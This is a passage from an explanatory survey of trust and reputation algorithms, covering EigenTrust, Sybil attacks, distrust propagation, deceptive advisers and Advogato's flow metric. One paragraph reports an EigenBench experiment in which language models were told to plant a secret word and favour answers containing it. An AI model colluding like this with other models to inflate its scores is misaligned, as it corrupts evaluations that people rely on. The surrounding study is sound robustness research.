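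The values in (Cᵀ)ᵏp add up to 1 because peers pass on all the trust they receive. Trust therefore decays with distance only through the factor (1 − a)ᵏ, which comes from the restart. Each hop multiplies trust by the same 1 − a, however good or bad the peers are. If Q has had one good file from R and none from anyone else, R gets all of Q's trust, just as it would after a thousand good files.

The choice of a therefore decides how much distance matters:

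| Restart share a | P | Q | R | Trust that has travelled seven hops or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.337 | 0.333 | 0.330 | 93% |
| 0.1 | 0.369 | 0.332 | 0.299 | 48% |
| 0.5 | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.143 | 0.8% |

As a approaches zero, the three scores become equal. With no restart, the trust would move around the loop forever and the scores would never settle. Even with a = 0.1, this small loop needs more than forty rounds to get close to its final values. Real networks have many overlapping paths, which mix the trust much faster. Kamvar and colleagues found that a simulated network of 1,000 peers settled in fewer than ten rounds.

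The restart also limits groups of malicious peers who trust only each other. Suppose P trusts only Q, and Q gives 90% of its trust to P and 10% to one of two such peers. Without a restart, trust would flow into the pair and never leave, until they held all of it. With a = 0.1 they hold 0.299 of the total, which is a lot for one link carrying a tenth of Q's trust. With a = 0.5 they hold 0.032. A large restart share limits such groups more, but it also keeps most trust close to the pre-trusted peers, so honest peers further away find it harder to earn a good score.

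### Dilution

In the three-peer network with a = 0.1, Q has had ten good files from R. If Q now gets ten good files from a new peer, S, who like R trusts nobody, Q's local score for R is still 10, but R's share of Q's trust falls from 1 to 0.5.

| Peer | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.369 | 0.369 |
| Q | 0.332 | 0.332 |
| R | 0.299 | 0.149 |
| S | – | 0.149 |

R's score has halved, although R has done nothing wrong and nobody thinks worse of it. If Q later found a hundred equally good peers, R's score would fall to about 0.003. In subjective logic, Q's opinion of R wouldn't change, because it depends only on evidence about R.

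The lower score can also make peers download from R less often. Kamvar and colleagues recommend choosing randomly among the peers who offer a file, with probabilities proportional to their scores. If only Q and R offer a file that P wants, R's chance of supplying it falls from 47% to 31% when S joins.

### Simulated attacks

Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust in simulated networks of around a hundred peers, three of them pre-trusted. They gave the attackers several advantages. Malicious peers started with ten connections instead of the ordinary peers' two, attached themselves to the best-connected peers, and answered requests for the most popular files. Good peers sent a bad file 5% of the time by mistake. A peer that downloaded a bad file tried other sources until it got a good one.

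Downloaders chose their sources in proportion to the global scores, with a 10% chance of picking a peer whose score was zero so that newcomers could earn trust. The baseline was a network with no reputation system, where downloaders chose at random.

| Threat model | Peers | What the malicious peers do | Result with EigenTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 63 good; malicious peers from 0% to 70% of the network | Send only bad files and praise others who send them | About 10% of downloads are bad |
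| B | As in A | Send only bad files and trust only each other, in a ring | About 10% of downloads are bad |
| C | 53 good, 20 malicious | Form the same ring but send some good files | At worst, 28% of downloads are bad |
| D | 63 good, 40 malicious | Some send good files and give all their trust to those who send bad ones | About 5,000 bad downloads for 400 good uploads |

When 40% of peers belonged to a malicious ring, about 87% of downloads were bad if peers chose sources at random and about 10% if they used EigenTrust. Much of that 10% came from good peers' mistakes. The ring failed because its members sent no good files, so hardly any trust flowed in from outside. Kamvar and colleagues add that without the pre-trusted peers, forming a ring would have raised the attackers' scores considerably.

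Threat model C did the most damage when half of the attackers' files were good. If fewer than half are good, the attackers' local scores eventually turn negative and honest peers stop trusting them. But a peer whose files are 60% good can keep its reputation indefinitely, because the local score subtracts bad downloads from good ones and so doesn't show the error rate. After 1,000 downloads, that peer has 600 − 400 = 200 points, the same as a peer that sent 200 files, all good.

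In threat model D, the attackers exploit the assumption that peers who send good files also report honestly. Kamvar and colleagues call the attackers who send good files "malicious spies". Their recommendations never lower their own scores, because ratings depend only on the files a peer sends. *Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation* (2026) notes that mainstream trust models still rarely penalise members for unreliable endorsements.

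Kamvar and colleagues estimate that spies needed about 400 good uploads to cause 5,000 bad downloads, whereas the attackers in threat model C needed more than 1,000. The comparison isn't quite fair, since one experiment had 40 malicious peers and the other had 20. It is still plausible that spies need fewer good uploads, because they can share their earned trust with peers who never have to send a good file.

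The results for very large shares of malicious peers, up to 70% in the experiments, depend on the assumption that the scores are always correct. A peer can't calculate its own score, because it could lie about it, so several other peers do the calculation and settle disagreements by majority vote. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious group making up more than 40% of the network could influence these votes.

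The honesty assumption also largely held by design in the simulations. In threat models A and B, peers with good files rated others truthfully and peers with bad files didn't, so the quality of a peer's files reliably indicated whether its ratings were truthful. The pre-trusted peers were never malicious. The experiments compared EigenTrust only with random choice, so they can't show how much of the benefit came from passing trust along chains. Peers who relied only on their own past downloads might also have avoided many of the bad files.

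Kamvar and colleagues discuss two other attacks without simulating them. An attacker could keep creating new identities to exploit the 10% chance reserved for unknown peers. They propose discouraging this by making identities harder to create. A peer could also send one virus in every hundred files and behave well otherwise. EigenTrust doesn't address this attack, which poses the same problem as Mallory's 99 honest signatures in the web of trust.

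### What a score leaves out

EigenTrust scores are only relative. In a network of 100 peers who all score 0.01, the peers may all be excellent or all be dreadful. In the first section, Alice would hire a mechanic only if the probability of a good repair was above some threshold. She can't apply such a threshold to an EigenTrust score, because 0.299 is R's share of the network's trust, not the probability that its next file will be good. She can use the scores to choose between peers, but not to decide whether to download at all.

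Normalising also makes strangers and bad peers look alike, because negative scores become zero. Mallory, who sent Alice five bad files, gets the same share of Alice's trust as somebody Alice has never met. Kamvar and colleagues accept this drawback. One benefit is that Mallory gains nothing by coming back under a new name, since newcomers start at zero too. But Alice can't warn anybody about Mallory. She can only give her trust to others, and if Bob has had good files from Mallory, his trust in Mallory still counts in full.

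A high score can also depend heavily on luck. In a test with 20 good peers and no malicious ones, Kamvar and colleagues had downloaders always choose the highest-scoring source. One peer gained a growing share of the downloads and more reputation as a result, but which peer did so changed from run to run. When the probability of choosing a source was proportional to its score, downloads were spread almost as evenly as when sources were chosen at random.

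Kamvar and colleagues say that the pre-trusted peers are essential, and that the system suffers if even one of them belongs to a malicious group. They suggest choosing very few, but leave open how to choose them. A network with nobody to trust at the start has no safe peers for the restart to return to. The pre-trusted peers needn't have the highest scores, and in the simulations they scored above average but rarely highest, because a peer trusted by many others can collect more trust than any single source supplies.

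### PageRank and EigenTrust's recent uses

EigenTrust is closely related to PageRank, the method Google's founders developed for ranking web pages. PageRank imagines a surfer who follows links at random and sometimes jumps to a new page. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) describes EigenTrust as the same idea applied to peer-to-peer networks, with ratings in place of links. PageRank's "damping factor" is the probability of following another link, 1 − a, so *Zoo of Centralities* (2025) identifies EigenTrust without a restart as PageRank with a damping factor of 1. The main difference is that jumps in standard PageRank can lead to any page, which would give every new false identity a little trust, whereas jumps in EigenTrust lead only to the pre-trusted peers.

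The blockchain network Optimism used EigenTrust in 2025 to distribute money to software projects. It budgeted up to 8 million OP, its own token, for developer tools, according to Optimism's *Season 7*. Trust flows from applications on the network to the tools they depend on, according to Carl's *Retro Funding S7*. It also flows from applications to the developers who work on them, and from those developers to the tools they use. Open Source Observer, which built the algorithms, counted 151 applicants with 345 code repositories.

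A relative score suits this task better than it suits Alice's, because the aim is to divide a fixed budget. Dilution still occurs, since an old tool's share falls if developers start using a new one alongside it. The original design gave pre-trust to a few people known to be honest, but here every project gets some, based on measures such as transaction volume or the number of "stars" users have given it on GitHub, a site for sharing code. One voter objected that stars are easy to manipulate. Optimism had let its citizens choose between three versions of the algorithm, but it ended these votes the following season because they were difficult without technical expertise, as it explains in *Evolution of Retro Funding in Season 8*.

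*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) applies EigenTrust to language models that judge one another's answers, to measure how well each model fits a set of values, such as kindness. It gives more weight to judges that score well themselves. Chang, Piff and colleagues acknowledge that this may not always be right, since kind models are probably better judges of kindness, but plainspoken models may not be better judges of plain speaking.

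Chang and colleagues also tested the method on graduate-level science questions. Fifteen models judged each other's answers without seeing the correct ones, and the resulting ranking had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the true ranking. This is good evidence that the models' combined judgement is informative, but weaker evidence for weighting the judges by their own scores. The scores ranged only from 0.048 to 0.076, so the highest-scoring judge had about 1.6 times the influence of the lowest, and a plain average might have done nearly as well.

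The main version of EigenBench has no restart and so no pre-trusted judges. Chang and colleagues added up to five colluding models, which put a secret word in their answers and were told to prefer answers containing it. The colluders' scores rose quickly with their number, but the other models' scores relative to each other hardly changed. In a separate variant, the calculation restarts at human judges, who take the place of EigenTrust's pre-trusted peers.

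Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* that a single global score also invites abuse in open networks of AI agents, because an agent can earn trust in one kind of task and misuse it in another. They propose a variant of EigenTrust for reputations that span several topics. Jøsang likewise requires the links in a chain to have compatible scopes, which a single score can't enforce.

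Any such system also needs ratings that reflect real dealings, and the public registries of AI agents don't yet supply them. ERC-8004 is a standard for blockchain registries where agents can sign up and be rated. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied its use on three blockchains up to May 2026. They found that few ratings came with evidence of a transaction and that between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, showed signs of coordinated fake identities. On Base, one of the three blockchains, removing those reviewers left 87% of the rated agents with no ratings. EigenTrust could ignore fake reviewers whom no chain from a pre-trusted peer reached, but most of these agents would then score zero, the same as agents nobody had used.

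Some researchers use payments instead of ratings because payments are harder to fake. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rates services for each buyer, starting with the services the buyer already pays. Trust then passes to those services' other customers, and from them to the new services they pay for. In a record of 66 million payments by AI agents, the best version ranked the buyer's next new service first for 23.6% of buyers, compared with 3.7% when services were ranked by their number of customers. Unlike EigenTrust, this method stops after three links and gives different buyers different ratings.

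*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) keeps a set of trusted starting members but gives each link a fixed capacity in money instead of a share of trust. An agent can pay a stranger only if short enough paths between them have enough unused capacity, as in Sequoia's flow model for keys. This avoids dilution, because if Q gives R a capacity of 10 and later gives S the same, R still has 10. But the total amount at risk grows with every link Q adds, whereas in EigenTrust Q never has more than one unit of trust to give.

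## Distrust, misleading recommenders and false identities

EigenTrust counts Alice's negative ratings as zero, so she cannot use it to warn other peers about Mallory. A system that records distrust would let her warn them, but it would also need a rule for what her distrust of Mallory implies about the people Mallory praises or rejects.

### Why two distrusts need not make trust

Suppose Alice distrusts Bob and Bob distrusts Carol. In *Propagation of Trust and Distrust* (2004), Guha, Kumar and colleagues describe two conclusions Alice could reasonably draw. If she thinks Bob's values are the reverse of her own, his distrust of Carol is a reason to trust Carol. If she thinks Bob's judgement is worse than hers, and Bob thinks Carol's is worse than his, she should distrust Carol strongly. The two links alone don't show which conclusion is right.

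If trust is +1 and distrust is −1, multiplying the values along a chain turns two distrusts into trust, since (−1) × (−1) = 1. The opposite belief favouring operator also turns two distrusts into trust. Adding the values gives −2, a stronger distrust. Guha and colleagues add them by replacing each value m with eᵐ before multiplying, since multiplying powers of e adds their exponents. One distrust then scores e⁻¹, or about 0.37, and two score e⁻², or about 0.14. But two links of full trust score about 7.4, compared with 2.7 for one, so this method needs a separate discount for long chains.

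Multiplication also gives wrong results in loops. If Alice trusts Bob, Bob trusts Mallory and Mallory distrusts Alice, the product around the loop is −1, which implies that Alice should distrust herself. Over many rounds, such results can outweigh the opinions users have stated directly.

A more cautious rule lets trust pass through any number of people but counts distrust only as the last link in the chain. If Alice trusts Bob and Bob distrusts Mallory, Alice counts that against Mallory and ignores Mallory's own ratings. If Mallory distrusts Carol, Alice still has no opinion of Carol. Multiplication would instead give (+1) × (−1) × (−1) = 1 and make Alice trust Carol.

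### The Epinions study

Guha and colleagues tested these rules on data from Epinions, a website where users reviewed products and marked other users as trusted or distrusted. Epinions paid reviewers according to how often people read their reviews. It added the distrust option about six months after its launch, partly because reviewers were manipulating the system. The data covered 131,829 users and 841,372 links, of which 85% expressed trust.

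They considered four kinds of propagation, each of which can suggest that Alice should trust Carol:

| Propagation | Evidence | Weight when combined |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Alice trusts Bob, and Bob trusts Carol | 0.4 |
| Co-citation | Alice and Erin both trust Bob, and Erin also trusts Carol | 0.4 |
| Transpose trust | Alice trusts Bob, and Carol trusts Bob | 0.1 |
| Trust coupling | Alice trusts Bob, and Bob and Carol both trust Dave | 0.1 |

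Only direct propagation follows a trust chain. The other three infer trust from similar patterns of trust, much as a shop recommends books that customers with similar tastes have bought.

Guha and colleagues hid one link at a time and predicted from the rest whether it expressed trust or distrust. They tested 81 combinations of methods on 3,250 links. Always predicting trust would be wrong only 15.3% of the time, so they also measured errors on a balanced set of 498 trust links and 498 distrust links, where that guess would be wrong half the time. The table gives the errors for one group of methods, on all links and then on the balanced set.

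| What propagates | Direct only | Co-citation only | All four combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust only | 7.7% / 17.5% | 8.0% / 19.0% | 7.7% / 18.0% |
| Trust, plus distrust for one step | 6.7% / 16.2% | 6.6% / 15.9% | 6.4% / 14.7% |
| Trust and distrust for many steps | 8.4% / 20.6% | 8.0% / 18.7% | 7.9% / 18.0% |

One-step distrust did best in every column, and its errors with all four kinds combined, 6.4% and 14.7%, were the lowest in the study. Many-step distrust, which used multiplication, did about as well as ignoring distrust, except for direct chains, where it did worse. Guha and colleagues did not test the additive version.

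The advantage of one-step distrust is modest. On the balanced set, the gap between 14.7% and 18.0% is about 33 links out of 996, and the lowest error among 81 combinations is probably partly due to luck. The ranking also depends on how the scores from different rounds are combined. The figures above use only the twentieth round. When Guha and colleagues added up the scores from all the rounds and gave short chains much more weight, many-step distrust did better on the balanced set, with an error rate of 16.2% compared with 19.0% for one-step distrust, with all four kinds combined.

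The method of turning scores into yes-or-no predictions mattered even more. For the results in the table, the program sorted the people a user had already rated by their scores, found where the new person fell, and chose the most common label nearby, so even the "trust only" row uses some information about distrust. With a simpler cut-off based on the overall share of trust links, using trust alone predicted trust for everybody. With this cut-off, many-step distrust along direct chains misclassified 36.5% of all links, more than twice the error of always predicting trust, while one-step distrust misclassified 11.9%.

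Co-citation alone did about as well as direct propagation, which surprised Guha and colleagues because it doesn't use ordinary transitivity. Much of the success may therefore come from shared tastes. Little can be learned about long chains from the study, since most of the tested pairs were only two links apart. The researchers could also test only pairs in which one user had chosen to rate the other, and such pairs may be easier to predict than pairs of strangers.

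### Learning what a liar's reports predict

One-step distrust discards everything a distrusted person reports, which wastes information if the reports are wrong in a predictable way. In *Bayesian Reputation Modeling in E-Marketplaces Sensitive to Subjectivity, Deception and Change*, Regan, Poupart and Cohen (2006) built a model, BLADE, to recover that information for buyers in online markets. They compared it with TRAVOS, which discounts advisers whose ratings have disagreed with the buyer's own experience, and BRS, which removes ratings that differ greatly from the majority's.

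BLADE instead learns how often each adviser gives each rating to good and bad sellers, then uses Bayes' theorem to infer a seller's quality from a rating. This is close to Jøsang's conditional approach, with the conditional probabilities learned from experience. The table shows what a buyer should conclude from the ratings of five kinds of adviser if, before any advice, the seller is equally likely to deliver on time or late.

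| Adviser | Chance of "satisfied" if on time | Chance of "satisfied" if late | Probability of on time after "satisfied" | Probability of on time after "unsatisfied" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Consistent liar | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Frequent liar | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Erratic | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Flatterer | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Once the buyer knows to reverse the consistent liar's reports, they are exactly as informative as the honest adviser's. The erratic adviser's and the flatterer's reports both leave her estimate at its starting value of 0.5, even though the flatterer's are much easier to predict.

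Discounting gives wrong estimates for both the consistent liar and the erratic adviser if the buyer sets her trust in an adviser to the share of his reports that were right. The liar is right a tenth of the time, so she trusts him at 0.1. If he reports that a seller is certain to deliver on time, she moves a tenth of the way from the base rate of 0.5 to his estimate of 1. This gives 0.55, although the correct estimate is 0.1. The erratic adviser is right half the time, so she trusts him at 0.5 and the same report takes her to 0.75, although it contains no information. The error arises because discounting treats this trust as the probability that an adviser knows the answer, but an adviser who guesses is right half the time anyway.

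In Regan and colleagues' example, a buyer has bought from one seller ten times, and the seller delivered on time nine times. An adviser rates the same seller "unsatisfied" nine times and "satisfied" once. The buyer learns that this adviser tends to report "unsatisfied" when deliveries are on time. The adviser then rates an unknown seller "satisfied" nine times out of ten, so the buyer concludes that this seller is usually late.

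The buyer doesn't need to know why the adviser's ratings are reversed. The adviser may be lying to a competitor, or he may care mainly about the condition of the goods and find that the slower sellers pack them better. But the buyer needs experience with different kinds of sellers, because the first ten ratings could also come from an adviser who is dissatisfied with everybody. His favourable ratings of the second seller make that unlikely.

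Regan and colleagues simulated a market with 20 advisers, 11 sellers the buyer knew and 11 she didn't. Deceptive advisers always reported the opposite of what they had experienced. As their share rose, the average error of BRS and TRAVOS rose, while BLADE's didn't change. When the advisers were noisy instead of deceptive, all three models got worse and performed about equally well. The deception test was the best possible case for BLADE, since an adviser who always reports the opposite gives the buyer as much information as one who is always honest.

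### Advisers who adapt

A more cunning adviser can exploit a buyer who has learned to reverse his reports. Suppose Mallory has behaved like the consistent liar in the table, and the buyer now asks him about his friend's shop, which always delivers late. Mallory truthfully reports that he was unsatisfied. The buyer reverses his report and puts the probability of an on-time delivery at 0.9. If she had ignored Mallory, her estimate would have stayed at 0.5.

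BLADE adjusts to change by giving less weight to old evidence. After each observation it multiplies its counts of past events by a constant δ between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.9, the total evidence can never exceed the equivalent of about ten observations, so a few unexpected results are enough to shift the buyer's estimates. However, her estimates are less stable while nothing is changing. In the simulation, this version recovered much faster when a seller's behaviour changed halfway through. Regan and colleagues tested only changes in sellers, noting that the method for advisers is identical. These changes were not a response to what the buyer had learned.

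Forgetting also works only after the buyer discovers that a report was misleading, so it does not protect against a single well-timed lie, like Mallory's false signature after 99 honest ones. An adviser could also rate every seller honestly except one he is colluding with. Regan and colleagues argue that this would do little harm because the buyer consults many advisers, but their argument depends on most of those advisers being independent of the seller.

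The protocol in Christiano's *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (2016) limits the damage that each malicious or incompetent user can do, even under very pessimistic assumptions, so there is no need to predict how advisers behave. A user's worst-case loss grows more slowly than the average number of interactions per user. If it grew with the square root of that number, for example, a hundredfold increase in interactions would increase the loss only tenfold, and the loss per interaction would fall to a tenth. The loss doesn't depend on how many users there are. This guarantee limits a user's total losses over time, but she still can't use it to determine whether the next report is true.

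### Sybil-proof reputation

An attacker can avoid the consequences of a bad record, or fabricate a good one, by creating more identities. Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that a large class of reputation systems cannot prevent this.

A reputation system can be treated as a function that takes a network of trust links and gives every member a score. The function is symmetric if the scores depend only on the pattern of links, so that members keep their scores when they are renamed. In a Sybil attack, a member splits into several identities, divides the trust it receives from others among them, and adds any links it likes between them. *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016) sets out two standards of resistance. A function is value-Sybil-proof if no such attack gives any of the attacker's identities a higher score than the attacker had before. It is rank-Sybil-proof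 if no such attack lets any of those identities catch up with somebody who used to rank above the attacker.

A symmetric function that ever ranks one member above another cannot be rank-Sybil-proof. Suppose Alice ranks above Mallory. Mallory creates a false copy of every member and links the copies to each other exactly as the real members are linked. The network now has two identical halves, and swapping the names between them leaves the pattern of links unchanged. A symmetric function must therefore give the false Alice the same score as the real one, so Mallory, who ranked below Alice, now controls an identity that ties with her.

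Copying a whole network may be impractical, but Loiseau gives a stronger theorem, under which no symmetric function is rank-Sybil-proof even if an attacker can add only one identity. Standard PageRank is symmetric and therefore vulnerable.

The proof doesn't apply if trust starts from particular peers. If Alice measures reputation by the chains that begin with her, Mallory can copy Alice's account, but no trust will start from the copy. EigenTrust's pre-trusted peers also break the symmetry, but a false identity can still raise Mallory's score. Suppose other peers send Mallory an amount of trust x in each round, and a = 0.1. If none of the trust that Mallory passes on comes back, her score is x. If she gives it all to a false identity that gives it all back, her score is x/(1 − 0.9²), or about 5.3x. In *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, Traupman says that a Sybil-proof system must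 be fully personalised and disputes EigenTrust's claim to resist these attacks.

Maximum flow, the method behind Sequoia's rule for keys, is value-Sybil-proof when Alice measures it from herself. All the flow to Mallory's false identities must cross the links from honest people to Mallory, so no false identity can receive more than she could alone. But maximum flow is not rank-Sybil-proof, because Mallory can lower other people's scores. Suppose Alice's link to Mallory has capacity 3, her link to Carol has capacity 2, and Mallory's link to Carol has capacity 2. Carol's score is 4 and Mallory's is 3. If Mallory replaces her link to Carol with one from a false identity that nobody trusts, Carol's score falls to 2, below Mallory's.

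PathRank, which scores each person by the best single path from Alice, meets both standards. If trust never rises along a path, then anyone whose best path runs through Mallory scores no higher than Mallory does. The best path to anyone who ranks above her therefore avoids her, and she can't damage it. However, Alice can't combine evidence from several chains, so ten independent recommendations give Carol no higher a score than the best one alone.

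In *MeritRank*, Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse accept that some attacks will succeed and try to make them less rewarding. They tested three kinds of decay on data from MakerDAO, a cryptocurrency project. Two made false identities less profitable: reducing trust with each hop, and reducing trust in members whom the rest of the network could reach only through a narrow connection. The third, reducing the weight of older links, made the attacks worse.

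### Advogato's limit on accepted attackers

Another approach limits how many false identities a community accepts. *Attack-resistant trust metrics for public key certification* (Levien and Aiken, 1998) used network flow to protect collections of keys. Levien then designed a flow metric for Advogato, a community blog for free software developers, where members certified one another.

The metric starts from a seed, an account that the site's operators trust, and gives each member a capacity that falls with distance from the seed. Flow runs from the seed along the certificates. A member who receives flow uses one unit to be accepted and can pass on the rest, up to c − 1 units for a member with capacity c. The program finds the maximum flow and accepts every member who receives at least one unit.

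The proof of its limit sorts members into three groups. Bad members belong to the attacker. Confused members are honest people who have certified at least one bad member. Good members are honest people who have certified no bad members, though they may have certified confused ones. All flow to the bad members must pass through confused ones. Each accepted identity uses one unit, so the number of bad identities accepted can't exceed the sum of c − 1 over all the confused members.

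Suppose Carol and Erin are the only confused members, with capacities of 4 and 3. They can pass on at most 3 + 2 = 5 units between them, so the site accepts at most five of Mallory's identities, however many she creates. A confused member with a capacity of 1 can't let anyone in. The same limit applies to honest newcomers, who can't join through a distant member with no spare capacity, even if that member knows them well.

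The limit depends on what the attacker can make confused members do. A blog post, *The Advogato trust metric is not attack-resistant*, describes an attack that leaves many confused members with substantial capacity. Capacities depend on distance from the seed, so a confused member close to the seed can raise the capacities of other confused members by certifying them. The attacker's gain can then grow with the square of the effort put into the attack. According to the post, PageRank avoids this problem because the attacker gains at most a small multiple of the confused pages' existing scores.

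Matt Brubeck replied that Levien's proof holds if the attacker can only persuade confused members to certify bad ones. The disagreement is therefore about which attacks are realistic. Persuading Carol to certify a plausible stranger is much easier than controlling all her certificates, but an attacker who steals her password does control them all. Levien's later chapter, *Attack-Resistant Trust Metrics*, reports that the metrics deployed on Advogato met their goals, but that good results require the abstract metric's assumptions to match how people use the site.

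### An impossibility result for recommendations

Some conflicts between desirable properties remain even when nobody is attacking. Andersen, Borgs and colleagues (2008), in *Trust-Based Recommendation Systems*, study a network in which some members have voted for or against an item, such as a product. The system must give everybody else a recommendation for it, a recommendation against it, or a neutral result. They propose five axioms:

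- **Symmetry:** names don't matter, and the system treats votes for and against alike.
- **Positive response:** if Alice's recommendation is neutral and she adds a link to a new voter who is in favour, it becomes favourable.
- **Independence of irrelevant stuff:** people whom Alice can't reach through trust links don't affect her recommendation, and neither do the links of people who have voted, since they have already made up their minds.
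- **Neighbourhood consensus:** if everybody Bob trusts votes the same way, and those voters have no other links, treating Bob as if he had voted that way too changes nobody else's recommendation.
- **Transitivity:** if Alice trusts group A more than group B, and B more than group C, she trusts A more than C.

Transitivity here applies to comparisons between groups, not to trust passing along a chain. Alice trusts group A more than group B if she would get a favourable recommendation when everyone in A votes in favour, everyone in B votes against, and nobody else votes. Symmetry in this sense still allows Alice's own position to matter, so it is compatible with personalised systems.

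Andersen and colleagues prove that no system satisfies all five axioms. In their counterexample, Alice directly trusts four members of A, three of B and two of C. Each of those three members of B trusts one further member of C, whom nobody else trusts.

| Votes in favour | Votes against | Count for Alice | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 4 to 3 | Favourable |
| B | C | 3 to 2 | Favourable |
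| A | C | 4 to 5 | Unfavourable |

In the second comparison, the members of B have voted, so their links to C don't count, and Alice hears only from the two members of C whom she trusts directly. In the third, the members of B haven't voted. The only person each of them trusts has voted against, so by neighbourhood consensus they count as three more votes against. By symmetry and positive response, the side with more votes wins each time. Alice therefore trusts A more than B, B more than C, and C more than A, which violates transitivity.

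The cycle arises because B's links to C count in one comparison but not in another. A system can satisfy any four of the axioms. For example, a system that counts only the votes of people Alice trusts directly is transitive but violates neighbourhood consensus, because it leaves out what her friends' friends think. Transitivity seems the most reasonable axiom to relax, since the others describe how people normally ask around for advice. Andersen and colleagues show that a weaker version of transitivity, which covers only groups whose members trust nobody outside the group, is compatible with the other four axioms.

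They also replace transitivity with two axioms about links. Trust propagation applies when Alice has as many links to Bob as Bob has to other people. If she has two links to Bob, and he has one each to Carol and Dave, she can replace hers with one link to Carol and one to Dave without changing any recommendation. Scale invariance means that duplicating all of a person's links makes no difference. The only system that satisfies these two axioms and the first four is a random walk. It starts at Alice and follows links at random until it reaches a voter, and she gets the recommendation it is more likely to reach. *A Novel Approach to Propagating Distrust* extends this work to distrust.

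The random walk also resists false identities. Mallory can affect the walk only once it reaches her, and her best option then is to end it with the vote she wants. Sending it through false identities can only produce the same vote or lose that vote. Personalised PageRank lacks this protection because its walk continues past voters, so Mallory may gain by changing where it goes next.

However, the random walk doesn't weaken trust with distance. If Alice trusts only Bob, Bob trusts only Dave, and Dave trusts only Carol, the walk always reaches Carol, and her vote counts exactly as it would if Alice had asked her directly.

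## Which rules make trust fall with each hop

Most rules weaken trust along a chain, unlike Andersen and colleagues' random walk, but they do so at different rates and for different reasons. Suppose that Alice hears about Carol through Bob, Dave and Frank, and that each of the four links has a strength of 0.9. The table shows each rule's result for this chain and for one twice as long. Non-increase means that derived trust never exceeds the strength of the weakest link, and per-hop decay means that every imperfect link lowers derived trust.

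| Rule | Four links | Eight links | Non-increase | Per-hop decay | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the links | 0.656 | 0.430 | yes | yes | no |
| Take the weakest link | 0.900 | 0.900 | yes | no | no |
| Symmetric noisy channel | 0.705 | 0.584 | yes, for links above 0.5 | yes, for links above 0.5 | no |
| Subjective logic, belief | 0.656 | 0.430 | yes | yes | no |
| Subjective logic, projected probability | 0.828 | 0.715 | no | no | no |
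| EigenTrust's restart weight | 0.522 | 0.272 | no | yes | no |
| PGP with complete trust | valid | valid | yes | no | no |
| Depth limit of three links | nothing | nothing | no | no | yes |

In the noisy channel model, each link passes on a message correctly nine times in ten and reverses it otherwise. The subjective logic rows use the uncertainty favouring operator, with an opinion of (0.9, 0, 0.1) for every link and a base rate of 0.5. The projected probability falls here only because it moves towards the base rate, which is below Frank's estimate of Carol.

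In the EigenTrust row, normalising turns every rating of 0.9 into a share of 1, so only the restart lowers trust. The restart share is 0.15, so each hop keeps 85% of the trust. Ratings of 0.1 would also give 0.522, so derived trust can exceed the weakest rating. Richters and Peixoto object to this kind of damping because it assumes in advance that long paths matter less, however strong their links are.

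PGP has no level of trust between marginal and complete, so its row rounds 0.9 up to complete. The row also leaves out GnuPG's default depth limit of five. A depth limit alone guarantees neither non-increase nor decay, because it has no effect on chains shorter than the limit.

### One operation along a chain, another across chains

Many of these rules fit a scheme that Theodorakopoulos and Baras (2006) developed in *On Trust Models and Trust Evaluation Metrics for Ad-Hoc Networks* for wireless devices that pass on one another's messages without fixed infrastructure. The operation ⊗ combines the links along a chain, and ⊕ combines the results of different chains to the same target. If Alice has one chain to a target with links a and b and another with links c and d, her derived trust in the target is (a ⊗ b) ⊕ (c ⊗ d).

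Route planning works the same way. The delay on a route is the sum of the delays on its links, and the best route has the smallest total. Trust rules use other operations in the same two places:

| Problem or rule | Along a chain | Across chains |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | add the delays | take the smallest |
| Route with the greatest capacity | take the smallest capacity | take the largest |
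| Best path by product | multiply | take the largest |
| EigenTrust | multiply | add |
| PGP's classic rule | count a signature only if the signer's key is valid | add up the signatures at each level of trust |

The scheme requires the two operations to form a semiring. Both must give the same result however the terms are grouped, and the order of the chains must not matter. There must also be a value for "I don't know", which cancels any chain it appears in and adds nothing across chains, and a value for a perfect link, which leaves a chain unchanged. Finally, ⊗ must distribute over ⊕:

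a ⊗ (b ⊕ c) = (a ⊗ b) ⊕ (a ⊗ c)

Distributivity lets each device combine everything it has heard about a target and send a single summary, which saves bandwidth. But Alice then can't tell whether several favourable chains all depend on one member, and Jøsang has criticised distributivity for this reason. Theodorakopoulos and Baras accept that complete information would give better decisions, but point out that several others may have vouched independently for that member.

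Some of the rules in earlier sections aren't semirings. Subjective logic isn't distributive. In evidence-based subjective logic, which is distributive, the result depends on how links are grouped. Sequoia has to examine the network as a whole because it can't just add the results of paths that share a link.

Theodorakopoulos and Baras add two requirements specific to trust: a ⊗ b must be no higher than a or b (non-increase), and a ⊕ b must be no lower than either. Under these requirements, a longer chain can still yield more trust than a shorter one. In an example from Richters and Peixoto, Alice trusts Chuck at 0.3 and Dave at 1, Dave trusts Chuck at 0.9, and Chuck trusts Bob at 0.6. Multiplying along the chain through Chuck alone gives Alice a trust of 0.18 in Bob, while the longer chain through Dave and Chuck gives 0.54. A rule that takes the path with the highest trust therefore ignores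 Alice's own low trust in Chuck.

Richters and Peixoto consider this too optimistic. They instead find everyone who has dealt with Bob directly, work out the best path to each, and average those people's ratings of him, with each rating discounted and weighted by the trust along its path. This gives about 0.40 in the example. Trust still falls along every path, but the final figure depends heavily on how the rule treats alternative paths.

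The non-increase requirement also permits very different rates of decay. One of the two rules that Theodorakopoulos and Baras propose gives each link a trust value and a confidence value, and multiplies both along the chain. The other multiplies the confidence values but combines the trust values like electrical resistors in parallel:

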